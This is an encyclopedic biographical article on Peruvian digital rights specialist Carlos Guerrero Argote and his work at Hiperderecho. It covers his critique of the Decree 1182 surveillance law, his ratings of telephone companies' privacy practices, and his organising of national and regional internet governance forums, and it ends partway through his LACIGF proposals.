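# Carlos Guerrero: career in Peruvian digital rights and policy work at Hiperderecho

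## Training and posts at Hiperderecho

Carlos Guerrero Argote is a Peruvian digital rights specialist, trained in law, who worked in the 2010s at Hiperderecho, a non-profit association in Lima that researches and defends human rights in digital settings. He wrote reports on state surveillance and internet policy, helped to organise Peru's national forums on internet governance, and became the association's policy director (*Director de Políticas Públicas*). Most information about his career comes from Hiperderecho's own publications and the forums' paperwork, which leave gaps and conflict on when he held each title.

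### Digital rights and internet governance

Digital rights are human rights such as privacy, free expression and equality, as they apply to the use of technology. In Hiperderecho's activity book for adults and children, *10 Derechos Digitales*, a spectacled bear called Hiperión introduces ten of these rights, with a puzzle for each. Some are constitutional rights applied to the internet. Anyone may ask a state body for a copy of the information it holds. Anyone may also publish online without prior control by the state or a company such as Facebook, although a person who harms someone else's reputation or privacy may face penalties afterwards. Privacy includes the choice of an encrypted app such as WhatsApp or Signal over text messages, which a third party can intercept.

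Another of the ten is the right of internet companies' customers to know beforehand about speed limits, download quotas and blocked content. Customers can also complain to the telecommunications regulator, OSIPTEL, if a company blocks a page. The remaining rights cover access to culture, sharing, parody, anonymity, tinkering with one's own devices, and doing business online without permits that the same business would not need offline.

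Governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society all take part in internet governance, which means making shared rules and practices for the internet. In Hiperderecho's *La Voz de la Internet Peruana* (2017), a report on what Peruvian internet users wanted from the state, Guerrero explained why so many parties are needed. No central body controls the network. Technical communities develop the protocols, private companies own the infrastructure, companies and users produce the content, and each party is subject to the laws of the place where it is based. A government that leaves out some of these parties will struggle to make an informed decision and to enforce it.

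The same report gives the example of Peru's own web addresses, which end in .pe. Red Científica Peruana has run them since 1993 under a private contract with ICANN, the corporation that assigns internet names and numbers worldwide. Users who answered Hiperderecho's survey wanted cheaper .pe addresses and a review of what they saw as a monopoly. But only the contract governs Red Científica Peruana's relations with ICANN, and Red Científica Peruana can set its prices alone. So Guerrero proposed modest remedies, such as asking it to publish yearly transparency reports and asking the government to open its commission on domain names to any civil society organisation that wanted to join.

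Forums on the subject usually follow the multistakeholder model, in which each of these groups is represented. The organisers of the National IGF of Peru (2016), the Peruvian version of the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF), held a public vote on the topics and then tried to balance the groups on each panel. Within civil society, Cortés (2014) complained in *La gobernanza de Internet* that the debate had focused too much on governance itself and too little on what governance involves.

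### The organisation

Hiperderecho dates from 2012. Its early work touched on free expression, copyright, privacy and computer crime, and for years it was more or less the only organisation in its field in Peru. Morachimo (2020), in *Digging Deep into Silent Internet Censorship in Peru*, called it the country's only digital rights organisation. Miguel Morachimo was its executive director and so not a neutral source, but CLADEM's *Hiperderecho*, a profile on the website of a Latin American women's rights network, describes it in much the same way.

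The Global Network Initiative's *Hiperderecho Joins GNI's Civil Society Constituency* (2021) sorts the association's work into community education, research, policy advocacy and technology development. The Initiative brings companies and civil society groups together to work on free expression and privacy. A single case can involve most of these kinds of work. In November 2019 the Peruvian government issued a decree against unauthorised transport services, which let the transport ministry list websites and apps and order every internet provider to block them within 24 hours, with no judge involved. Hiperderecho's lawyers filed a freedom of information request and learned that the ministry had asked for 18 blocks in the first few days, including some of Facebook pages. Less than a month after the decree, as Morachimo recounts, the association filed a constitutional claim. It also asked the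 telecommunications regulator to rule on whether companies that obeyed the orders were breaking Peru's net neutrality rules, and began building Error404, a public database of blocked sites. The database later documented the blocking of streaming sites too.

Hiperderecho also works on gender-based violence online. After Legislative Decree 1410 of 2018, it campaigned to tell people that digital sexual harassment is a crime that victims can report, and ran workshops for teenagers and teachers in several regions. According to CLADEM, its website Tecnoresistencias offers legal, technical and social advice on such cases.

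Foreign organisations funded the projects that have a named funder. The Media Democracy Fund paid for a 2016 report on surveillance, Internews for the 2017 report on internet users, and Internews and the Global Network Initiative for the blocking database. This funding exposes the association to political risk in Peru. Hiperderecho's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, lists seven bills since October 2023 that threatened the work of non-governmental organisations. One would have barred groups that receive international aid from contracting with the state. In June 2024 a congressional committee merged five of the seven into a text that required groups using international aid for "political activism" to register, and allowed the state's aid agency to strike them off.

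It is unclear how many people work at Hiperderecho, but the acknowledgements of the 2017 report suggest a small office. They list four people besides Guerrero, as well as a group of design students who helped with the campaign.

Miguel Morachimo ran Hiperderecho for most of its first decade. MyData's *Miguel Morachimo*, a speaker biography for a December 2020 conference, lists him as founder and executive director, and OpenAIR's *Miguel Morachimo* lists him as director as early as 2013. He studied law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru and earned a master's degree in law, science and technology at Stanford. Before Hiperderecho, according to WILMap's *Miguel Morachimo*, a contributor page at Stanford, he worked for law firms, in local government and as in-house counsel at a large telecommunications company. That last job is relevant because much of Hiperderecho's later work dealt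 with telephone companies.

He still held the post in May 2021. Dilmar Villena Fernández Baca, according to his curriculum vitae, started as a legal and policy analyst in October 2019, served as legal director through 2021, and took over the post in January 2022. Guerrero does not appear as executive director in any of these sources.

### Law degree and fellowships

Guerrero studied law at the Universidad Nacional Mayor de San Marcos, a public university in Lima. *¿Por qué derogar el Decreto Legislativo 1182?* (Guerrero and Morachimo, 2016), a report opposing a decree on telephone surveillance, gives the fullest account of this training. Its author note describes Guerrero as *bachiller en Derecho* and Morachimo as *abogado*. In Peru, the *bachiller* is an academic degree, while *abogado*, or lawyer, is a separate professional title that comes later. Villena, for instance, took the first in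 2017 and the second with a thesis in 2020. It is unclear whether Guerrero had the professional title by the time he became policy director, since the later biography mentions only "a law degree".

The same note lists fellowships in programs of the Universidad de Palermo, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee and the South School on Internet Governance. It gives no dates or course titles, so the institutions are the best guide to what Guerrero probably studied.

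The Center for Studies on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information (CELE), at the Universidad de Palermo in Buenos Aires, studies speech and the law, including internet regulation. Cortés wrote the critique of internet governance there. CELE also runs a regular workshop, and Villena spoke at the eleventh edition in 2023 on the use of the internet to criminalise speech. That makes the workshop a plausible candidate for Guerrero's fellowship, though nothing confirms it.

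In Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), government, business, academics and civil society jointly set policy for the Brazilian internet, including .br addresses. It is perhaps the best-known example of the multistakeholder model in a permanent institution rather than a yearly meeting. Peru has no close equivalent, and in the 2017 report Guerrero remarked that Red Científica Peruana, unlike its counterparts elsewhere, had never set up a permanent body of this kind to manage .pe.

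The South School is a training course on internet governance for Latin America. *Gobernanza y regulaciones de Internet en América Latina*, compiled by Belli and Cavalli for the school's tenth anniversary, covers infrastructure, privacy, cybersecurity and technological change. Vinton Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, wrote one of the prefaces, and Edison Lanza, then the Inter-American human rights system's special rapporteur for freedom of expression, wrote the afterword. At the school, a law graduate would have learned about the engineering side of the subject, which a Peruvian law degree does not normally cover.

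Guerrero's other biography mentions "post-graduate studies on Internet Governance" without naming a school. This could refer to the South School or to a course not mentioned elsewhere.

### Researcher and policy director

The two biographies contradict each other on Guerrero's job. Necessary and Proportionate's *Carlos Guerrero*, an undated entry on the website for a set of international principles on surveillance and human rights, lists him as "Policy Director of Hiperderecho since 2014". The May 2016 report on the surveillance decree lists him as an *investigador* (researcher) and as secretary general of a youth group of the Internet Society.

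The 2016 title is better supported for that year because it appears in a dated report that Hiperderecho published and Guerrero wrote with one co-author. Guerrero may have joined in 2014, and whoever wrote the undated entry may have attached that start date to a later title. Small organisations also use titles loosely, so Guerrero may have been called a researcher on the cover of a report and policy director in front of a foreign audience. No document supports either explanation, so the year in which Guerrero became policy director remains uncertain.

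In April 2016 Guerrero coordinated the first National IGF of Peru, using a Hiperderecho email address, and spoke for civil society on one of its panels. *La Voz de la Internet Peruana*, published a year later, credits the main research and the writing to "Carlos Guerrero Argote" in its closing credits, with no job title.

That report is the best evidence of Guerrero's research on subjects other than surveillance. From 22 December 2016 to 31 March 2017, Hiperderecho asked visitors to a web page which reforms Peru needed to boost its digital ecosystem. They could vote for other people's proposals or add their own. More than 500 people took part. Hiperderecho merged duplicates and removed stray answers, which left 27 proposals with 1,987 votes in total. A proposal to let people do official paperwork online got 464 votes, and one to make public bodies' computer systems work together got 265.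 Guerrero sorted the proposals into nine subjects and set out for each one the state of Peruvian law, what the voters wanted, and which authority to petition for what.

An open web poll of 500 volunteers is weak evidence of what Peruvians in general want, and Hiperderecho did not present the sample as representative. Comparing the respondents' wishes with existing law produced more useful findings. Reliable figures were often missing, including the number of computer crime cases and the sentences courts had imposed, which anyone would need to argue sensibly for heavier penalties. Respondents also kept voting for rules that Peru already had. One proposal would have given investigators of physical or sexual violence immediate access to security camera footage. A decree of September 2015 already obliged camera owners to hand over such recordings to police and prosecutors, but by May 2017 the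 government had not issued the regulations to put it into effect, so voters were right that the access was missing in practice. Guerrero concluded that Peru should coordinate and strengthen its existing institutions before creating new specialised ones.

The policy director's duties have to be inferred from the posts around it. According to Villena's curriculum vitae, the analyst in 2019 and 2020 did legal research, policy analysis and advocacy, supported court cases and presented findings to the leadership. The legal director planned the litigation and oversaw legal analysis of public policies. The executive director represented the association, sought partners and made the major decisions. The policy director presumably ranked between the analysts and Morachimo, followed bills and decrees, prepared the association's position and argued for it in public. Hiperderecho still says it studies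 every legislative and policy initiative that may affect rights online. By Villena's time, though, the executive director oversaw legal, research and technology areas but no separate policy area, so the post may have disappeared or merged into the legal area.

The last dated document that places Guerrero at Hiperderecho is the report of the National IGF of Peru, held in Lima on 5 December 2019. Guerrero represented Hiperderecho on the organising committee and moderated the session on cybersecurity and cyberdefence, while Morachimo spoke at the closing ceremony. The report does not include Guerrero's job title. Villena had joined as an analyst two months earlier, so the two probably overlapped, if only briefly. No departure date or later post for Guerrero has been found, and because the name is common, a Carlos Guerrero in another job after 2019 could easily be someone else.

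## Surveillance law and telephone companies, 2015 to 2019

Much of Guerrero's legal writing concerns Legislative Decree 1182, which the Peruvian government issued on 27 July 2015. The decree, which critics nicknamed the *Ley Stalker*, lets police locate a mobile phone without first asking a judge. It also makes telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' communications for up to 36 months, which is known as data retention.

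### How the decree works

The Peruvian government's stated aim in article 1 of *Decreto Legislativo 1182* (2015) was to strengthen the fight against common and organised crime through police use of information technology. A switched-on phone stays in contact with nearby masts, and a phone company can estimate the phone's position by comparing its signal strength at each mast.

Under the original rules, the officers investigating a crime asked a specialised police unit for the phone's location. The crime had to be in progress (*flagrancia*) and carry a penalty of more than four years in prison, and the location had to be necessary to the investigation. In Peruvian law, *flagrancia* also covers cases in which a suspect flees, is identified by a witness or from camera footage, and is found by police within 24 hours.

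The specialised unit then went directly to the phone company, which had to give immediate access to the location and let police follow the phone in real time. The company did not hand over the content of calls. Companies must be available for these requests 24 hours a day, every day of the year, and risk administrative, civil and criminal liability if they do not comply, according to the Global Network Initiative's summary of Peruvian law, *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance*.

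A judge became involved only after the police had made their request to the company. The police went to the prosecutor, who asked a judge to validate what they had done, up to 72 hours after that request. The judge could annul the measure or approve it for up to 60 days, and could extend it any number of times.

Companies must retain data for 12 months in a system that police can consult in real time. They must then keep it for another 24 months in an archive and deliver it within seven days of a request. Police need a court order to access retained data, including a phone's past locations, but not to learn where a phone is now. The government justified the difference by citing urgency.

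The decree does not define the data that companies must keep. Guerrero and Morachimo interpreted the data to include call records, locations, times, and the type and volume of internet traffic for every customer of every telecommunications service.

### The case against the decree in 2016

Guerrero and Morachimo based their May 2016 report on article 2(10) of the Constitution, which requires a judge's reasoned order to open, seize or intercept communications "or their instruments". The government argued in article 6 of the decree that police who ask for a phone's location intercept nothing, so article 2(10) does not apply. Guerrero and Morachimo replied that connecting a phone to the network is part of communicating, so its location belongs in the same category as the time and length of a call, which Peruvian law already protects. They also pointed out that location can be as private as what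 the caller says, because a few days of tracking will show where someone sleeps, whom they visit and whether they have been to a hospital.

They had some good authority for this. In 2010 the Constitutional Tribunal adopted the Inter-American Court's view, from *Escher v. Brazil* (2009), that privacy covers the numbers called, the identity of the speakers, and the frequency, time and duration of calls. But two other passages they attributed to the Tribunal come from the individual opinions of two of its judges, as their own endnotes show. None of these passages mentions location. They all deal with data about a call or a message, but a phone reveals its position even when nobody is using it. The argument covers an unused phone only if its contact with a mast counts as a communication, which no court they cited had decided.

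Guerrero and Morachimo also noted that the government had required a judge to validate each request afterwards, which would be odd if it thought the data had no special protection. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a government can add a safeguard that the Constitution does not require.

If article 2(10) covers location data, police need a court order before obtaining it, and evidence they obtain without one has no legal value. Guerrero and Morachimo cited a 2004 case in which the Tribunal held a dismissal void because the employer had obtained a worker's messages unlawfully.

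#### Crimes in progress

The decree's defenders relied heavily on the exception for crimes in progress. Hiperderecho's *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 05091/2020-CR* (2020), a letter to Congress that Guerrero and Morachimo signed, reports what some of them said in 2015. Roberto Pereira of the Instituto de Prensa y Sociedad, a press organisation, accepted that the measure affected privacy but thought it legitimate because police could use it only during a crime and when they needed to. José Álvaro Quiroga, a former head of data protection at the justice ministry, had in mind a phone just used for extortion or kidnapping, and called it nonsense to protect criminals' data in the name of privacy.

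In their 2016 report, Guerrero and Morachimo based their reply on the text of the Constitution. It allows police to arrest a person or enter a home without a court order when a crime is in progress. The clause on communications contains no such exception, so they concluded that an ordinary law cannot create one.

In an endnote, Guerrero and Morachimo addressed the objection that the drafters of the 1993 Constitution never considered real-time phone tracking because they could not have imagined it. They wrote that the drafters certainly knew about tapping landlines and could have allowed it during a crime in progress. In their view, the best explanation for why the drafters did not is that intruding on communications is potentially more harmful than other intrusions, and complicated enough to need a judge's control.

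This answer is decent for wiretaps but weaker for location. Someone who thinks finding a phone is less intrusive than listening to its calls can accept everything the drafters decided about wiretaps and still allow the decree. So the inference from the Constitution's silence depends on the earlier claim that location deserves the same protection as a conversation. It is also hard to accept that intercepting a call is always worse than an arrest, which takes away a person's freedom. The endnote cites no record of the drafters' debates that might show what they meant.

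The practical objections are stronger. Police often cannot know that a crime is in progress before they have the location, so in practice a third party's statement would be enough to start tracking someone. Officers who had tracked a phone would then have a reason to make an arrest, because they could face sanctions if the request proved unjustified. However, Guerrero and Morachimo overstated the legal test. They wrote that the Tribunal requires at least closeness in time and the suspect's presence at the scene, but the ruling in their endnote requires only one of these.

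They also doubted that the tool would catch many criminals. A criminal can use a public phone, call over the internet or throw the handset away, and a location estimate is of little help in a market or a tall building. The point about location estimates is in tension with their earlier statement that a phone's location reveals exactly where its user is. The two can be reconciled, because an estimate too rough for an arrest can still show which clinic or neighbourhood someone visits every week.

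#### Review after the fact

Guerrero and Morachimo argued that a judge who reviews a request afterwards cannot undo the intrusion. They said the procedure breached due process, partly because the person affected had no way to see the file, and the presumption of innocence, because police have to assess someone's guilt before asking for the location. The second objection would apply equally to any investigative step, including one that a judge approves in advance, because police always need some suspicion first.

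Their comparison with existing law was more persuasive. Article 230 of the Criminal Procedure Code already let a prosecutor ask a judge for a phone's location, with the same four-year sentence threshold, and required companies to provide it immediately. The decree therefore gave the police more power than the prosecutors who are supposed to direct them.

The government replied that the ordinary route took too long to catch anyone in the act. That is plausible for a kidnapping, since even the emergency procedure now in article 230 allows the prosecutor, the judge and the company 24 hours each, according to *Vigilados en secreto*, a Hiperderecho report on surveillance and secrecy (León Pacheco, 2025). But the government offered no figures on how long judges had taken or how many requests they had refused, as Hiperderecho (2016) complained in a leaflet against the decree. Without those figures,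 nobody could tell whether a faster emergency judge would have solved the problem.

#### Data retention

Guerrero and Morachimo considered it disproportionate to keep three years of data on everyone. Guerrero returned to the test of proportionality in a 2018 talk on regulating technology. Companies already had to keep billing and call records for three years so that OSIPTEL could supervise them. The decree extended this duty to all communications data and all services, changed its purpose to criminal investigation, and made no distinction between suspects and everyone else. Following the UN human rights office, Guerrero and Morachimo argued that collecting such data interferes with privacy even if nobody looks at it. They called the result legalised mass surveillance. That description goes rather far, because police can open the records only with a court order, though this requirement does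 not prevent leaks or theft.

The government argued in its explanatory memorandum that criminals were increasingly using mobile phones and that police had no legal framework for acting against them. It supported this with two tables of crime figures for 2014 and 2015, neither of which counted crimes involving a phone separately. According to the 2016 leaflet, the government had also copied whole paragraphs from a Colombian essay that concluded data retention was unconstitutional.

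Guerrero and Morachimo suggested that the police had more basic problems than a missing legal framework. In a 2014 census, almost 40% of police stations lacked adequate and permanent water, sewerage and electricity, and only 38.5% had their own adequate internet connection. These shortages make it less likely that the missing framework was what held detectives back, though they don't show that retained data would be useless to them.

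The report's main foreign precedent is the European Union's data retention directive, which the EU's Court of Justice struck down in 2014. The court accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate reason to keep data, but found that the directive set no adequate limits on whose data companies kept, gave no special protection to professional secrets, and lacked clear rules on security and destruction. Guerrero and Morachimo found most of the same faults in the Peruvian decree, but acknowledged that the ruling did not bind Peru. They also cited a Paraguayan bill, nicknamed *Pyrawebs*, to keep everyone's traffic data for 12 months. Paraguay's legislature shelved the bill because it objected to how far the means went, not to the aim, so neither precedent rules out a narrower form of retention.

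Guerrero and Morachimo asked for only a partial repeal, which would have removed the three-year retention duty and police access to location without a court order. Police would still have been able to locate phones under article 230.

### What happened to the decree

The government did not take up these criticisms. In October 2015 the interior ministry had approved a protocol for how police and companies would handle requests, and classified it as reserved. Hiperderecho's 2020 letter says that an organisation called Justicia y Transparencia won a court order for its release in 2017, and that the ministry then appealed to the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal Constitucional's case file, *Exp. 02834 2018 PHD TC* (2025), probably concerns the same suit but gives an account less favourable to the claimant. The claimant sued in February 2017 for the protocol, statistics on its use, the reports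 behind the decree and the internal police audits. An appeal court in Lima rejected the claim in May 2018, and the claimant took the case to the Tribunal. Whatever the Tribunal decided, León Pacheco still described the protocol as secret in August 2025. No ruling on whether the decree itself is constitutional has been found.

Because the protocol and the audits were not public, the best public evidence on how police used the decree came from one company. Telefónica, which operates as Movistar in Peru, reported approving 9,595 location requests in 2015, 33,115 in 2016, 44,359 in 2017 and 103,069 in 2018. It refused 12 in 2018. Guerrero and Morachimo called this almost a tenfold increase in the 2020 letter. That is a little misleading, because the decree existed for only five months of 2015. From 2016 to 2018, the number roughly tripled. Still, 103,069 requests is about 280 a day at a single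 company, which is a lot for an exceptional measure. The figures do not show how many requests judges later validated or how many led to an arrest.

The letter opposed a bill to extend the decree to preliminary investigations of crimes against life, liberty and property, and of organised crime. Guerrero signed it as policy director on 4 August 2020, eight months after the December 2019 forum. He and Morachimo quoted the decree's defenders, who had justified it on the grounds that it applied only to crimes in progress, and the government, which had said that ignoring any of the three conditions would make its use illegitimate. Unlike the 2016 argument that the decree was unconstitutional from the start, this one allowed legislators to reject the bill without agreeing that the original decree was wrong. They also argued that the proposed list of crimes covered almost the whole Penal Code, and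 that the bill's sponsors had given no figures on how well the existing powers worked.

Congress nevertheless expanded the decree in 2021 with *Ley Nº 31284*, which amended the articles on its purpose, its conditions and the companies' response. Police no longer need a crime to be in progress. According to León Pacheco, they can now request a location during preliminary investigations of a long list of offences, including corruption-type crimes against the public administration, drug trafficking and illegal mining. Companies have 24 hours to respond. The amendment kept the four-year threshold and the later review by a judge.

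In September 2024 the interior minister, Juan José Santiváñez, announced that 800 police officers would be able to obtain locations, up from 37.

A further amendment, the Congreso de la República's *Ley Nº 32303* (2025), tightened the rules somewhat. It allows access only when the location is "indispensable" to the investigation, and requires that the access be authorised and that police carry it out with due guarantees. On 10 April, the Congreso de la República (2025) overrode the president's objection to the text. The law does not specify who must authorise access, and it does not change the procedure for later validation. If it required a judge's authorisation, it would have met Guerrero and Morachimo's main demand nine years after they made it. Four months later, León Pacheco still described a system in which police go to the company first.

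In November 2025 the defence committee unanimously approved another amendment, which then went to the full Congress for debate. The Congreso de la República's *Comisión de Defensa aprueba por unanimidad geolocalización contra el crimen* (2025) presented it as a way to remove bureaucratic obstacles to real-time tracking. A separate bill, the subject of Osiptel's *Informe N° 092-DPRC/2025* (2025), would cover phones in Peru that use foreign numbers. Hiperderecho has not changed its view of location data. In *Poder público sin habilitación constitucional*, a report mainly about spyware, Villena Fernández Baca (2026) argued that tracking cannot count as minor surveillance, because it reveals where people work, worship and seek medical care.

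### Rating the telephone companies

Since the decree sends police straight to the phone companies, a customer's privacy depends partly on how those companies respond. Guerrero, Borgioli and Morachimo (2019) rated six of them in *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* ("Who defends your data?"). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, funded the research, and its model was the foundation's series of reports on US companies, begun in 2011. Groups in Colombia, Mexico, Brazil and elsewhere had already adapted the series. Hiperderecho published the first Peruvian edition in November 2015, and the 2019 report was the second.

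Companies could earn up to one star on each of five criteria, in halves or thirds:

- **Privacy policy:** it has one, writes it in simple language, and explains how long and why it keeps data.
- **Court order:** it requires one before handing over the content of communications, and also before handing over stored metadata, such as times and locations.
- **Notification:** it tells customers about government requests for their data as soon as the law permits.
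- **Transparency:** it publishes the number of requests, the circumstances in which it hands over data, and statistics on the reasons and types of data.
- **Commitment:** it has challenged improper requests in court, and has defended privacy in debates on new laws or made public commitments to it.

| Company | Privacy policy | Court order | Notification | Transparency | Commitment | Total out of 5 |
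|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movistar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bitel | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Claro | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Inkacel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Entel | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Olo | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Only Movistar passed. It was the largest provider, with about three quarters of fixed internet connections and 37% of mobile ones. Several companies had improved since 2015. Guerrero and colleagues attributed this mainly to the companies adapting to current law, and partly to the stricter standards that multinationals must meet in other countries. They did not reprint the 2015 scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

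The researchers used only what the companies published on their own websites, and they did not check whether the companies kept their promises. They sent a draft to all six companies, and one replied. They set the criteria above the legal minimum, so a company could obey every Peruvian privacy law and still do badly.

The researchers graded published policies, so their ratings could miss what companies did in practice. Movistar received credit for requiring court orders, but in 2018, the year before the report came out, its parent company approved more than 100,000 police requests for locations under a decree that requires no prior court order. The policy was also looser than the rating suggests, because Movistar, Bitel and Claro each earned half a star for stating that they required "a court order or legal mandate" before handing over content, and a legal mandate could be a law that does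 not require a judge's approval.

The zeros are also hard to interpret. Guerrero and colleagues gave the same zero to a company that lacked a practice and to one that had it but did not publish it. They argued that companies could notify customers of requests under Decree 1182 because the decree did not forbid it. But for ordinary interceptions, according to the Global Network Initiative's summary, companies need the prosecutor's permission to tell the customer. Some of the zeros for notification may therefore reflect legal caution more than indifference to privacy. Guerrero and colleagues anticipated this and wanted any company that thought the law barred notification to publish its reasoning and show that it had tried to change the rules.

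No later scores have turned up, so the table describes the companies as they were in early 2019.

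## National and regional internet forums, 2015 to 2019

While campaigning against the surveillance decree, Guerrero helped run internet policy forums for Peru and the wider region. He began in a youth network, then moved on to the national Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and later to the regional IGF for Latin America and the Caribbean (LACIGF).

### The Youth Observatory

The Youth Observatory is a special interest group of the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes the development of the internet and has local chapters. It grew out of a 2015 programme in which the Internet Society and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee introduced 120 young people from the region to internet governance. Guerrero's Brazilian fellowship may have been a place on this programme. According to ICANNWiki's *Youth Observatory*, the participants chose a name and aims by the end of September,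 wrote a "Youth Declaration" in three languages, and first met in person at that year's global IGF in João Pessoa, Brazil. In February 2016 the Internet Society recognised the group, which made it eligible for the same funding, advice and logistical help as a local chapter. The group had about 80 members early on, most of them aged 18 to 25, and about 1,200 by March 2019 (Youth Observatory, 2019).

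Guerrero was secretary general by May 2016, but the Internet Society gave Guerrero's title as "project manager" in February 2017. No description of the secretary general post has turned up. Guerrero's known work for the group was mostly speaking on its behalf, writing and raising money.

Cavalli (2016), in *Youth aren't the future. We're the present*, quoted Guerrero's view that young people bring a perspective "free of the past". In the Internet Society interview *They are young and passionate. They will rule the future Internet* (2017), Guerrero argued that people who have used the internet since childhood will be using it for the next 50 years. This is a better argument because it gives young people a stake in the internet's rules, whereas people new to a debate can easily repeat its old mistakes. Guerrero also wanted members to speak about regulation, cybersecurity and the digital economy,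 not only "youth issues".

The group's main event was Youth LACIGF, held just before the regional forum. An unsigned Internet Society call for the first edition, in San José, Costa Rica, in July 2016, described a meeting without panellists, where participants would discuss access, human rights, surveillance and youth participation in small groups, then report back. Guerrero probably wrote the call or helped to write it, having repeated several of its sentences almost word for word in the 2017 interview. Guerrero said the group had by then trained more than 100 people through this event and its courses, and also announced a call for papers by young authors, which led to a book later that year.

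Funding was a constant difficulty for Youth LACIGF. Cerqueira (2017) wrote in *Youth IGF of Latin America and the Caribbean (Youth LACIGF)* that potential funders doubted whether an event run by young people was serious. A Carlos Guerrero led the funding group for the August 2019 edition in La Paz, according to YouthLACIGF's *4th Youth IGF of Latin America and the Caribbean* (2019). He is probably Hiperderecho's Guerrero, because the 48 attendees included a Carlos David Guerrero from Peru, but the organisers did not give his employer.

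People in this field often represented several organisations at once. *ISOC* (Guerrero, 2016) reported on a leadership workshop for the Youth Observatory at the global IGF in December 2016. Four days later, Guerrero signed *Electronic voting* (Guerrero Argote, 2016) as a member of Internet Society Peru. It reported on a session where Guerrero had spoken for Hiperderecho, warning that Latin American governments were introducing electronic voting without enough transparency.

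### The Peruvian IGF

Hiperderecho started Peru's national forum. In the second half of 2015, it held three meetings in Lima with guests from the national IGFs of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, then invited anyone interested to help organise a Peruvian one. The fullest account is *New guys in the neighbourhood*, a chapter credited to Carlos Guerrero Argote in APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2017*. Guerrero helped run the event the chapter describes, but the account is fairly candid.

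The first committee had seven members, from Congress, the foreign ministry, a university, a phone company, the software industry and two non-profits. In practice Hiperderecho did all the work, and the others voted on its decisions. The forum took place on 21 April 2016, two weeks after a general election that had taken up most of the public's attention. It had 21 invited speakers and 40 attendees. Afterwards the committee members lost touch, and some left their jobs.

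In February 2017 Hiperderecho held a public meeting to revive the project. Elaine Ford, who chaired Internet Society Peru and also directed another non-profit, offered to lead the second edition. Guerrero represented Hiperderecho on the new committee, which also included Red Científica Peruana and a consulting firm. The government had no seat because of staff changes.

The new members worked harder but also wanted decisions that suited their own plans. Ford, for example, wanted to pair the forum with an event sponsored by ICANN. The worst disagreement was over speakers. Members were supposed to balance expertise, sector and gender, but the first drafts were based only on expertise, and some panels consisted entirely of men. The committee agreed on a final list at the end of May, about a week before the forum opened on 6 June.

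Google had paid for the first forum, and in 2017 it also advised on the organising, which Guerrero thought eased the tension. The other sponsors included Facebook and ICANN. Guerrero wrote that no sponsor had interfered with the topics or speakers. Outsiders could do little to check this because, as he acknowledged, the organisers had not published the budget or the committee's decision-making rules.

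The committee also chose the topics. IGF Peru's *Second National IGF of Peru* (2017) records 567 votes in a public poll on the agenda, but the committee did not treat the result as binding and decided by simple majority. Guerrero conceded that neither edition had been properly bottom-up, though some central control seemed normal in the region.

Voters in the forum's poll could not tell what effect they had, and Guerrero had just criticised the Peruvian state for a similar failing in how it handled public comments. *La Voz de la Internet Peruana*, the survey report that Hiperderecho finished a month before the forum, included a proposal, with 71 votes, to publish every draft rule on technology for comment. Guerrero pointed out that public bodies had been required to publish their draft rules since 2009. Congress had also run a website since 1996 where people could comment on bills, but he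 found no record of a legislator using the comments. The report therefore suggested a law requiring congressional committees to consider them.

Guerrero noted that gender violence, discrimination and privacy lay behind some proposals, but survey respondents hardly raised them directly. A forum that strictly followed such a poll might have left these issues out, which is a reasonable argument for giving a committee some discretion.

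Attendance at the second forum was more than four times that of the first, then fell by more than half at the third:

| Attendees | April 2016 | June 2017 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 21 | 59 | 19 |
| Private sector | 7 | 52 | 12 |
| Academia | – | 27 | 9 |
| Technical community | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Government | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Not specified | 10 | – | 24 |
| **Total** | **40** | **173** | **75** |

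The organisers skipped 2018 to rethink the forum. In September 2019 Hiperderecho called an invitation-only meeting with Red Científica Peruana and Ford's organisation, a less open start than in 2017. They then brought in a university centre, an education organisation and the government's digital secretariat, giving the government a seat again. The six-person committee that resulted, which included Guerrero, put Hiperderecho in charge of the logistics and the agenda.

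The third forum, in December 2019, had sessions on infrastructure, regulation, digital citizenship and cybersecurity. Of the 75 attendees, 39 were men, 34 were women and two did not specify their gender. The figures by sector are less reliable, because almost a third of attendees gave no sector and the count includes only one person from government, although the programme of the National IGF of Peru lists four speakers from state bodies.

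Guerrero moderated the cybersecurity session, which had one official from the digital secretariat and two speakers from law firms. Nobody came from the interior ministry or the army, although Guerrero had written in 2017 that both helped make cybersecurity policy and were less open than other parts of the state.

Guerrero had also complained that Peruvian debates on internet governance always seemed to involve the same people. The programmes of the National IGF of Peru support this. Seven of the 21 speakers on the 2016 programme, including Guerrero, Morachimo and Ford, had a role again in 2019. The forum held its sixth edition in 2022, and the IGF lists Ford as the forum's coordinator.

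### Proposals for the regional forum

LACIGF has met since 2008, with LACNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the region, as its secretariat. By 2019 many participants thought it was losing relevance, and Raúl Echeberría led a review. The review had gathered 30 interviews and 11 written comments by 5 July, according to a LACIGF progress report (2019). Guerrero made ten proposals in an undated paper on LACIGF's website. The paper was probably one of the comments, because it refers to the 2019 meeting as still to come. The review led to new bylaws in November 2021, after about 160 people from 22 countries had taken part, according to LACNIC's *LACIGF 14 and New Bylaws* (2021). Some of the later changes resemble Guerrero's proposals, but no source credits him with them.

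#### Seats and money

Guerrero wanted civil society's seats on the organising committee to keep rotating, with published terms and selection criteria. Candidate organisations would have to be legally registered in the region, be at least two years old, have at least two full-time workers, and show that they worked on internet issues regionally. LACIGF had used similar rules in 2018, when the Panamanian organisation IPANDETEC won a seat.

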